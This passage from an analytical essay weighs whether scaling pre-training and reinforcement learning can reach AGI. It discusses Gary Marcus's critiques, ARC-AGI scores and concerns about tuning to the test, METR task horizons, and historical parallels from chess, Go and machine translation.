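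Software followed the same course. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI agents rewrote Bun, a 500,000-line software project, in another programming language in less than two weeks. The agents also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, and drafted patches for them. These successes fit Marcus's account of where the method works, because programmers can check both kinds of work by running tests, but they don't fit the view that AI had stalled.

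The later stages of training may also reach a limit. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these stages, which often rely on artificial RL tasks, have begun to match and overtake pre-training in compute use. This is better evidence than the Twitter posts Sutskever relied on in 2025. Gains from RL are cheap only while RL is a small share of the budget, so the rising costs that made pre-training less attractive in 2024 are now starting to affect RL too. Developers may soon want something else that is cheap to scale.

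### Marcus's reply to the theorems

Marcus gave his latest answer on 22 November 2026, after Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He credited much of it to Alpöge, a gifted mathematician who had guided the work for months. He argued that the rest depended on the proof language Lean and its library mathlib, resources that few other fields have. Hundreds or thousands of people wrote mathlib's more than two million lines of mathematics in a form that computers can check.

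The point about human guidance is fair for this theorem but doesn't apply to all the others. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. Lean also can't account for the results by itself, because it only checks proofs and something else has to come up with them. But automatic checking makes RL much easier in mathematics, which supports Marcus's narrower conclusion that the same progress will be harder in medicine or business.

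He compared the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and had little effect outside chess. The comparison is strained because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. A better version of his worry is that the latest gain in mathematical skill may not have come with a similar gain in other skills. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that proving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a company's tax. People could test this by giving successive models the same contracts and tax returns to see whether they improve as fast as they do at proofs.

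### Continuing the paradigm or replacing it

Marcus thinks the turn to RL and reasoning proved him right. He wrote in early 2025 that developers' need for new techniques bore out a central claim of his 2022 article. Believers in scaling think the turn proved them right, because using more compute kept producing better systems. Both sides can cite the same events because nobody had agreed on what would count as scaling. Sutskever told Patel that it is ambiguous whether a new training method counts, and in 2024, according to The Decoder, he complained that everyone "neglects to ask, what are we scaling?" The answer depends on which of the three readings of "the current paradigm" one has in mind.

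If the paradigm is pre-training alone, it had probably not stalled by GPT-4.5, but its gains had become too small to justify their cost. Genewein and colleagues say that scaling it further is insufficient for AGI, though they appeal to widespread agreement and don't offer a proof. They are very likely right in practice, given the shortage of text and the cost of each further step. Whether unlimited pre-training would reach AGI in principle is still unknown, because the companies found a better use for their money before anyone could find out. So the practical version of Marcus's claim about pure language models holds up well.

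If the paradigm also includes RL, long reasoning and tools, the claim that it has stalled is false as of December 2026. Whether it can reach human-level AGI is still an open question, but many who work on it doubt that the present version can. Genewein and colleagues describe a "relatively broad consensus" that it would need additions such as continual learning, much longer working memory and more robust decision-making in interactive settings.

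But they don't think such additions would replace the paradigm. They count a change as an evolution of the paradigm if a large research community is already working on it with the biggest models, and reserve "paradigm shift" for things like entirely new architectures or ways of optimising a network. Whether a change counts as an evolution therefore depends partly on how many people are working on it. If several large laboratories solved continual learning next year, Genewein and colleagues would call the solution an evolution of the current paradigm, while Sutskever could call it the "something important" that had been missing.

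On the widest reading, the paradigm is deep learning of any kind, which can't have stalled while one of its recipes is still producing better systems. It is much harder to find evidence about whether deep learning is enough to reach AGI, because this reading includes neural methods that nobody has invented yet, and one of those could succeed even if every existing method failed.

Marcus rejects even this reading, since he thinks neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argued from leaked source code that at its centre was a 3,167-line program of classical if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

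The leaked code shows that Claude Code is a hybrid, but not that the rules made it better. A reader who agreed with Marcus noted in the comments that developers had put symbolic code around language models almost from the start, such as simple text matching to screen GPT-3's output. If the symbolic part was there when the models programmed badly, its presence alone can't explain why they now program well. One could measure what each part contributes by running the same rules around a 2023 model, then running the newest model with as few rules as possible. If the old model did nearly as well as the new one, Marcus would have a strong case.

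### Claims that no result can refute

Suppose that in 2028 a company adds a continual learning method to a very large model, and the result is AGI. A believer in the scaling hypothesis could say that a neural network trained with enormous amounts of compute had reached AGI, while Marcus could say that pure scaling had failed and a new technique had been necessary. Both descriptions would be accurate and would match what each side had predicted, so neither would have to change its view.

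Believers in scaling make their claim untestable by counting every successful method as scaling. Amodei's hypothesis comes close to this, because his list of what matters includes any training objective that can keep scaling, and usually the only way to find out whether an objective can is to try it. His claim would still be false if progress stopped altogether, but no change of method could count against it, even though Marcus says AGI requires such a change.

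A sceptic can nearly always credit a gain to something other than scale, because developers change the data, the training stages and the software around a model at the same time as its size. Training a bigger model with nothing else changed could in theory refute Marcus's claim about pure language models, but no company has a reason to do this at today's largest scale.

Sceptics can also keep changing the ability they say is missing. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes people who respond to each success by saying that nobody had ever doubted it, then promise to reconsider when AI does the next thing. Marcus has a partial defence, since he says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. That prediction was specific and came before the results. But he did not specify how much these methods would help,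 so his prediction would have fitted either a modest improvement at contest problems or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The remedy is to specify the recipe before the result is known, including which changes are allowed and what would count as failure. A believer might predict that by the end of 2028, a system built by pre-training, followed by RL on tasks a computer can check, with parameters that stay fixed after release, will do a video editor's job for six months as well as a competent person. Larger budgets and faster chips would be allowed. If the system succeeded only after it was changed to update its parameters on the job, the prediction would have failed, though the believer could still welcome the new recipe. A sceptic might predict that ten times as much RL of the same kind won't halve the rate at which a model invents facts in research reports.

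Outsiders would also need to know what the companies did. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026, it said little about the model or the procedure behind them. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the announcement gave almost no way to tell whether the system was a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. A company could allow a fair test without making its secrets public. It could describe the recipe to an independent auditor before training starts, and the auditor could report afterwards whether anything but the scale had changed.

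## Whether rising scores show progress toward general intelligence

Even with an auditor, people would need a test to decide whether a prediction had come true, and most public evidence about AI progress consists of test scores. Sarma and colleagues point out that both sides expect those scores to keep rising. Believers in scaling expect this because they think AI is approaching AGI, while Sutskever expects it because he thinks present methods will keep improving without getting there. Rising scores therefore can't show which side is right, so the evidence has to come from how a system got its score.

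### How a score can rise without the ability

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure, such as mathematical ability. The score is only evidence about the construct. Kearns applies the idea to language models. Users want a model that can file their taxes and don't really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

The simplest problem with test scores is that questions can leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve half the questions it hasn't seen, and its training data included 40 of a test's 100 questions along with their answers. It gets those 40 right from memory and 30 of the other 60, so it scores 70 instead of 50. Researchers can look for leaks by changing details that wouldn't matter to someone who understood the question. Kearns cites several studies in which rewording a question, or changing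 the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores.

A developer can also raise a score without any leak by training a model on thousands of questions that resemble the test. The model gets better at that kind of question, but people usually take the score to mean something broader. Narrow practice can have the same effect even when nobody intends it. If a "reasoning" test consists mostly of mathematics and code, a model with a lot of practice in those subjects will do well on it but may still reason badly about other subjects, such as the terms of a lease.

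Rising scores in every subject are weaker evidence of a general ability in AI than they would be in a person. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists take this as a sign of general intelligence. The statistical method used to study this pattern in people also finds one dominant factor in language models' scores, but Kearns found that this factor seems to reflect the size of the model. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, so their scores would rise together even if the skills had nothing else in common.

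### What the ARC-AGI puzzles require

Chollet, who thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, designed a test in 2019 to resist all of these shortcuts. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows the solver usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by a rule, such as recolouring the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right within two attempts.

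*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains why memorised skill shouldn't help. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private. The rules draw only on ideas that children typically have before age four, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another, so knowing more facts is no advantage. A puzzle's three examples are also too few to learn a statistical pattern from.

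For about five years the design worked. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by having a computer search through combinations of hand-written rules. Scaling up pre-training barely helped. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 made the breakthrough in late 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper for the third version of the test, the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they had only pre-training and no reasoning stage. If "the current paradigm" is read most narrowly, as pre-training alone, enormous increases in scale didn't teach models to solve puzzles that take people about 30 seconds each.

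But the skill is also quite specific. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the solver always looks for the simplest rule and that each puzzle has exactly one correct answer. Few problems at work are like that. The paper also quotes Chollet's own December 2024 statement that ARC-AGI is "not an acid test for AGI".

A system can be good at ARC-AGI's grid puzzles and little else. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters that solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored only 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Yet o3 could write software and discuss medicine, while the small network could only solve grid puzzles. A high score is evidence of general ability only if the system wasn't built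 or trained for the puzzles.

### From 3 per cent to 95.8 per cent

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, or make one rule depend on another, and take people about five minutes each. As of December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model, at 37.6 per cent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent.

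Better models account for only part of the rise. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that prompts a model, stores its notes and checks its answers. Poetiq built one that raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. With a newer OpenAI model and further changes to the prompt and code, Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles that December. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes the whole episode as an example of tuning to a test.

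Chollet and colleagues also suspect that the models were trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve such puzzles, keep the solutions that a program verifies, and train the model on the reasoning that produced them. Repeated millions of times, this covers the space of possible puzzles so densely that a new private puzzle will closely resemble several old ones, even if the model has never seen any of the private puzzles.

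Chollet and colleagues drew their evidence from Gemini 3. The test gives a model its grids as numbers, and the prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to the format, but much weaker evidence that the exposure raised its score, because anyone can learn the colours from the public puzzles. The researchers accept that they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped.

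### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most seven kinds of action, but gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI gets

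(h/a)²

for that level, with h/a capped at 1.15. Taking twice as many moves as the person therefore earns 25 per cent, and ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. A system would get about the same score by finishing only the first, deliberately easy level of every game, taking four times as many moves as a person. An ordinary person wouldn't necessarily finish every game either, although it is often said that humans can solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it if at least two finished.

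The models' scores also depended heavily on memory. Under the original rules, a model could carry its written replies from one move to the next but not its hidden reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of one game when it was allowed to keep that reasoning and compress its history if it grew too long. No leading model had previously got past the game's first level.

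ARC Prize has since reported scores for both versions, a standard set-up with only written notes and an adapted one that uses the provider's own memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2 per cent, slightly above the 79 per cent that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November.

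The adapted score is probably the better measure of learning, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago and the memory features contain no hints about the games. ARC Prize originally objected to a different kind of help, namely human-written strategies that suit only some games. A Duke University harness containing such strategies had raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one public game but left it at zero on another. The standard score also tests whether a model can select what to write down, which is useful to know about a system that might do someone's job.

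If ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both measured a single ability to learn new things, a model that did very well on one should do at least fairly well on the other. ARC Prize's results for 2026 don't fit that expectation:

| Model | Listed | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
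| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3 come from the adapted set-up, which accounts for some of the jump. But even triple GPT-5.6's score would be below 25 per cent. Either GPT-5.6 had learned the grid format more than the general skill, or the games require abilities that the grids don't, such as exploring and choosing a goal. In both cases, its 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 was much weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seemed.

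GPT-6's success is more impressive because it came within six months of launch, on private games designed to be unfamiliar. GPT-6 also used about half as many moves per level as the typical person. But the adapted run cost about $19,000, or around $340 for each of the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 a game before bonuses. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires human efficiency, so whether GPT-6 meets it even within these games depends on whether one measures efficiency in moves or dollars.

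Nobody outside the companies knows how much the leading models were trained on similar games, but one system whose workings are public gives some evidence of what the games require. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model, compressed to run on a single graphics card, that tested ideas about each game in short bursts of moves. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard without changing its parameters in response to the test games.

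Chollet and colleagues hoped in January that ARC-AGI-3 would lead to entirely new ideas. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices working together, with no single decisive component. This explanation counts against the view that such games need an undiscovered learning principle. But Frieder built the system for this contest, and one of the chosen entries used RL-trained parameters, so its score is poor evidence of general intelligence.

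### What people concluded, and what they had said before

ARC Prize set a fairly clear standard in its launch paper for ARC-AGI-3. An AI would beat the test by matching people's efficiency, on average, across private games it had not seen before. GPT-6 did that in September. ARC Prize also called the gap between AI and people a moving target that would require new tests, which fits its refusal to call GPT-6 AGI.

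Some of its other expectations now seem much too confident. In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were firmly in the realm of science fiction. By November, AI had used fewer moves than people on unfamiliar games and, separately, had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, though whether a refutation shifts a paradigm is still debatable.

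Chollet's criterion, from December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. That test could apply Chollet's criterion directly. If ordinary people find the tasks easy and AI fails, AGI hasn't arrived by that criterion. If ordinary people also fail, a low AI score won't be evidence either way, because the criterion doesn't require AGI to beat people at everything.

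The consultancy Forrester drew the opposite conclusion from the same games. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* cites GPT-6's result and the firm's earlier forecast that a first stage of AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030. But that first stage isn't AGI under the definition used here, because it is a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision" and can't reliably fill the gaps in its own knowledge.

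Sceptics who relied on low scores did worse. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous" in July, two months before GPT-6 reached 99.9 per cent. OpenAI said the low score had puzzled it, because GPT-5.6 had already solved an old open problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture. A model that could do research mathematics was failing at simple games, which makes it harder to treat ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of general reasoning. The low score was never good evidence that GPT-5.6 couldn't reason.

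### Testing more abilities, and testing real work

Bakshi objects that available benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence requires, so gains on them can't show that a system meets the requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to cover more of these requirements in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They took ten broad abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, vision and memory, from a psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted them equally. A score of 100 per cent means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, but both scored at or near zero on storing new long-term memories.

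GPT-5's scores follow the same pattern as the invented ten-ability example, so the separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 is several generations old by now, and its total shouldn't be used to represent the systems of December 2026. The total also depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally. If most jobs require long-term learning, a system that scores zero on it lacks far more than a tenth of general intelligence.

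Another approach is to measure work directly. The research organisation METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can finish by itself half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human professional. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that more recent data suggested a faster pace. By late 2026, leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

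If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it would take roughly four years to go from eight hours to 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. That would not show that AI could hold a job for six months, because a job is usually a long series of smaller tasks in which the worker has to remember earlier ones and find out what the employer wants. A long programming problem with a clear goal tests much less of that. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work in which each task depends on the one before. If ten tasks must all succeed, each with an independent 50% chance, the whole series succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

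FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests programming more realistically by grading whether a project's maintainers would accept a change to its code. They might reject a change that passes every automatic test because, for instance, it duplicates existing code or makes later repairs harder. In the comparison Anthropic published in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 per cent, compared with its 93.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Maintainers' standards are partly unwritten, and AI is still far from meeting them reliably.

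Even a test made of real tasks may not show how AI affects real workers. In a METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are long out of date and the result probably wouldn't hold now, but it is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people whether AI helped.

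### Telling generalisation from coverage

A model might do well on a new task because it can generalise, or because it was trained on many similar tasks. Sarma and colleagues propose looking at how models perform once training runs cost $10 billion or more. If those models do well on unfamiliar reasoning, questions about cause and effect, and long problems with many steps, the case that scaling is sufficient for general intelligence becomes much stronger. If they remain brittle despite the extra compute, the case that something besides scale is needed becomes much stronger.

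The first difficulty is that, at the 2.5-fold yearly growth in cost assumed earlier, a $10 billion run wouldn't come until around 2029. Developers will also have changed their methods by then, so success wouldn't show that scale was responsible. And testers would have to decide which tasks are unfamiliar to a model whose training data is secret. Sarma and colleagues say that designing a test to separate generalisation from sophisticated interpolation is an unsolved problem.

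They suggest tests that add new questions every month, tests that generate their questions as they are taken, and private tests with strict limits on access. All three help against leaks but do less against practice, because a developer who knows what kind of question to expect can produce a million of them to train on, as Chollet and colleagues think happened with the grids.

A better test would vary how unfamiliar the tasks are. If rising scores come from coverage, a model's score should fall steeply as tasks become less like its training data, and bigger models should improve mainly on familiar tasks. If they come from generalisation, the score should fall less steeply, and the fall should shrink as models grow. A developer could also train two models the same way but leave grid puzzles and games out of one model's training data. If both then did about equally well on ARC-AGI, practice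 on such tasks couldn't explain the score. Developers could afford to do this with small models, though sceptics or believers could fairly doubt that the result applied to the largest ones.

Both experiments need a measure of how similar two tasks are, and ARC Prize has already used a rough one. When its designers made a new game, they asked whether one program could solve both the new game and an existing one while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. An auditor with access to a company's training tasks could compare them with the test in the same way.

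## What earlier AI methods reached by steady improvement

Older AI methods also improved steadily for years. Some reached their goal, and others had to be replaced by new methods. People who cite this history as a warning are often thinking of the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating early success on a hard problem as proof that more of the same will solve it.

### The first-step fallacy

The name comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who studied machine translation in the 1950s. Researchers had built mechanical dictionaries, which converted a text into another language piece by piece. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a RAND Corporation paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, quotes Bar-Hillel's account of the work. Researchers made so much progress in the first year that many thought a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion, because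 the problems they had solved were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. Over ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research and mainly learned how complicated grammar and meaning are.

Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and unexpected difficulty in game playing and problem solving. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the program he wrote with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old beginner.

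The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in his paper that, on that view, a man who climbed a tree would be making "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". He then described two ways of falling short. Progress might get harder and harder, as it does for an object approaching the speed of light, or the method might reach its limit, as climbing does at the top of the tree. He thought AI's difficulties were of the second kind. He was still making the argument in 2012, using the example of a man who climbs a hill hoping to reach the sky.

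Pointing out the fallacy removes a bad argument for success, but it doesn't show that the last step will fail. We know that climbing a tree won't get anyone to the moon because we know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. In 1965, nobody knew how far the existing methods could go or how far they needed to go.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, made a similar objection in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims in Dreyfus's paper: that computers have limits, that AI had stagnated, and that the limits were close to what programs could already do. The first claim doesn't help researchers unless someone can say where the limits are. Papert denied that AI had stagnated and argued that Dreyfus had no other good evidence that the limits were close.

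Papert's best evidence was a chess game. Dreyfus had written that no program could play "even amateur chess". While his next paper was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. When a newsletter printed the game with his sentence as the only comment, Dreyfus complained that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence of the sentence, but he had also predicted that "the boundary is near". Papert pointed out that either the boundary lay beyond the ability of most human players, in which case it wasn't near, or Dreyfus had no reliable way of finding it.

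Papert also complained that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. This is an early version of the argument for scaling, and it was right about chess.

Another part of Papert's reply is less convincing. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and their successors work on narrow technical problems that an outsider might not recognise as progress. But people in a stalled field may also work on narrow technical problems, so the comparison can't show whether AI was advancing or had stalled.

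Papert's most useful idea was a list of four barriers: a task may be impossible for any finite machine, impossible until somebody has a better theory, too expensive, or delayed because too few people have the skills. Dreyfus thought AI faced the first. Papert thought the main obstacles were money and people, because an intelligent system would need a great deal of knowledge and would therefore have to be large. One of his examples of something too expensive was a memory of a billion bits, about 125 megabytes.

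### Chess

A typical chess program tries its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on, to a certain depth. It scores the positions at that depth, partly by counting pieces, and chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. Each move by either player is called a ply. A typical position allows about 38 moves, but programs can skip many lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. According to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), searching one ply deeper then means examining about six times as many positions, compared with 38 times as many in a full search.

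Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, measured how much the extra depth improved play. He built a dedicated chess machine called Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Thompson* (2005). He had Belle play matches against itself in which one side searched a ply deeper than the other. The deeper side gained an average of 246 rating points per ply in his first experiment and 217 in the second. These gains are large, since a player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about 76 per cent of the points.

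Thompson's figures are uncertain because each match had only 20 games. Heinz's *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (2000) gives a formula for the uncertainty, and by that formula a 15–5 win is compatible with a true advantage of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz concluded that none of the published experiments could show whether the gains were shrinking, and that each match would need at least 1,000 games. He then had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play 14,650 games against itself at different search depths.

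| Program | Depths compared | Rating gain per ply |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, first experiment | 3 to 8 plies | 246 |
| Belle, second experiment | 4 to 9 plies | 217 |
| Fritz 6 | 7 against 6 | 169 |
| Fritz 6 | 9 against 8 | 118 |
| Fritz 6 | 12 against 11 | 84 |

The two programs aren't directly comparable, but Heinz was 95 per cent confident that an extra ply was worth less to Fritz 6 at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8. At the greater depths, the side searching deeper won less often and drew more, while its rate of losses stayed about the same.

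IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, before Heinz published this. The returns from deeper search did diminish, but computers still became good enough to beat the champion. Anyone who found the decline in 1990 and concluded that search would not be enough would have been wrong.

Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, made a better forecast that year. They reported that their machine examined 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of 2552. They planned to make it more than a thousand times faster, and wrote that this alone might make it stronger than Kasparov. Each extra ply of search requires examining six times as many positions, so a thousandfold speedup would add nearly four plies. At the 200 points per ply that they quoted, those plies would add about 770 points and raise the machine's rating above 3,300. Kasparov's rating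 was about 2,800, so a third of that gain would have been enough to match him.

They needed some of that margin. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu gives Deep Blue's sustained speed in 1997 as 200 million positions a second, about 270 times Deep Thought's. At the old rate, that speedup should have added about 620 rating points, enough to score nearly 90 per cent against Kasparov. Deep Blue scored 58 per cent, winning 3½ to 2½, though six games are too few to measure its strength accurately.

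Thompson's own forecast also held up well. He later recalled very rough calculations from the early 1980s, which suggested that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Deep Blue's basic search in 1997 reached about 12 plies, although it searched to about 40 in lines where one side had few real choices.

Deep Blue's chess knowledge improved as well as its speed. In its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, it was level after four games, but he found its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, the team made chess knowledge its first priority and speed its second. They put as much knowledge as they could on a redesigned chip, and between games they adjusted how much weight the machine gave to different features of a position. They could have made it two to four times faster with more software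 work, but chose to spend the time on its chess knowledge.

Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, credits the success of game programs to a combination of better understanding, better algorithms and much faster hardware, so chess isn't a pure example of scaling a fixed method. Still, deeper search did far more than many AI researchers had expected. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a playoff for the 1980 computer championship in which Belle easily beat Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves. It calls the result perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge, and adds that people in AI were slow to accept the idea.

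Chess programs kept improving well beyond the level of the human world champion. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) rated the best program at nearly 3,300. It also estimated that doubling a program's speed added about 30 rating points, down from 50 a decade earlier.

### Go

Dreyfus put chess and Go in the same class of games, which he thought were too large to calculate completely and required an overall intuition that digital computers lacked. Both games are finite, so a search that examined every possible continuation would play either one perfectly. The question was how well search could play on a real computer.

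Go is much harder to search than chess. A position typically allows about 250 moves, and even with ideal pruning of the kind used in chess, each extra ply multiplies the positions to search by about 16. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look about two and a half plies further ahead in Go, compared with nearly four in chess. Judging who is winning is also harder. Counting pieces gives a rough answer in chess, but in Go all the stones are alike and their value depends on the pattern they form.

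In 2006 Go programmers found a partial solution, called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, tracks which moves tend to win, and tries those moves more often in later games. With more compute it can play more trial games and choose better moves. Within a few years, programs had improved from weak amateurs to strong ones, and in 2013 one beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. But they were still much weaker than the best players. In December 2014, *The New Chess World Champion* said that people still had "some breathing room at Go".

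DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, ten months later, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two kinds of deep neural network, one to suggest promising moves and the other to estimate who was winning.

These networks did much of what Dreyfus had said calculation couldn't do. He had argued that a chess player "zeroed in" on an interesting part of the board before counting out moves. Computers beat the chess champion with very little of this ability, but in Go it seems to have been essential to progress. Dreyfus's description of what was missing fitted Go better than chess, but he was wrong to think that a digital computer couldn't supply it.

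Nobody knows whether search alone would eventually have beaten the best Go players, because after AlphaGo researchers had little reason to find out. A better method replaced it, but that doesn't prove that search alone had reached its limit.

### Machine translation

The limit is easier to see in machine translation. By the 2000s the best systems learned from large collections of text, and one of their main parts was a language model that scored how naturally each candidate translation read, based on how often short sequences of words appeared in its training text. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and his colleagues at Google trained such models on up to two trillion words. Translation quality, measured by how closely the output matched human translations, improved with each doubling of the text and was still rising at the largest size they tried.

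Their models used sequences of up to five words, so each word depended on at most the four before it. To choose between "is" and "are" in the sentence "The keys that my brother left on the kitchen table are missing," a model needs to know that the subject is "keys", but the previous four words are "on the kitchen table". More text makes the counts more accurate, but "keys" is still outside the sequence. Longer sequences don't solve the problem, because most of them are too rare to count reliably in any amount of text. Other parts of the system sometimes caught such mistakes, but the language model couldn't learn to avoid them.

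Neural networks could use information from the whole sentence, and Google began moving its translation service to them in 2016. Both the old and new models were trained to predict words, as today's language models are in pre-training. The old models improved steadily, but their design limited that improvement in a way that more text couldn't fix.

### What would have distinguished the cases in advance

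More compute or data kept improving results in chess, Go and translation. In chess, this and some added knowledge were enough to beat the champion. Go and translation systems reached a much higher level only after researchers changed the method. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the upward trend alone. The shape of the curve would also have been misleading, because gains from search were shrinking in chess, where the existing method succeeded.

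A forecaster first needed to know how far away the target was. Chess players and programs had ratings on the same scale, so the builders of Deep Thought knew that it was about 250 points short. In Go, the head start that a program needed also measured the gap. But the translation score compared a system's output with reference translations, and no particular score meant that the system was as good as a professional.

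They also needed to know how much computing it would take to close the gap. In chess, Thompson's experiments gave a rough estimate, and IBM could provide that much. Murray Campbell, another member of the Deep Thought team, told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that technology made speed "an easy way to make progress", whereas adding chess knowledge was harder. Go programmers also knew that more trial games helped, but the remaining gap was large and each step up required much more computing.

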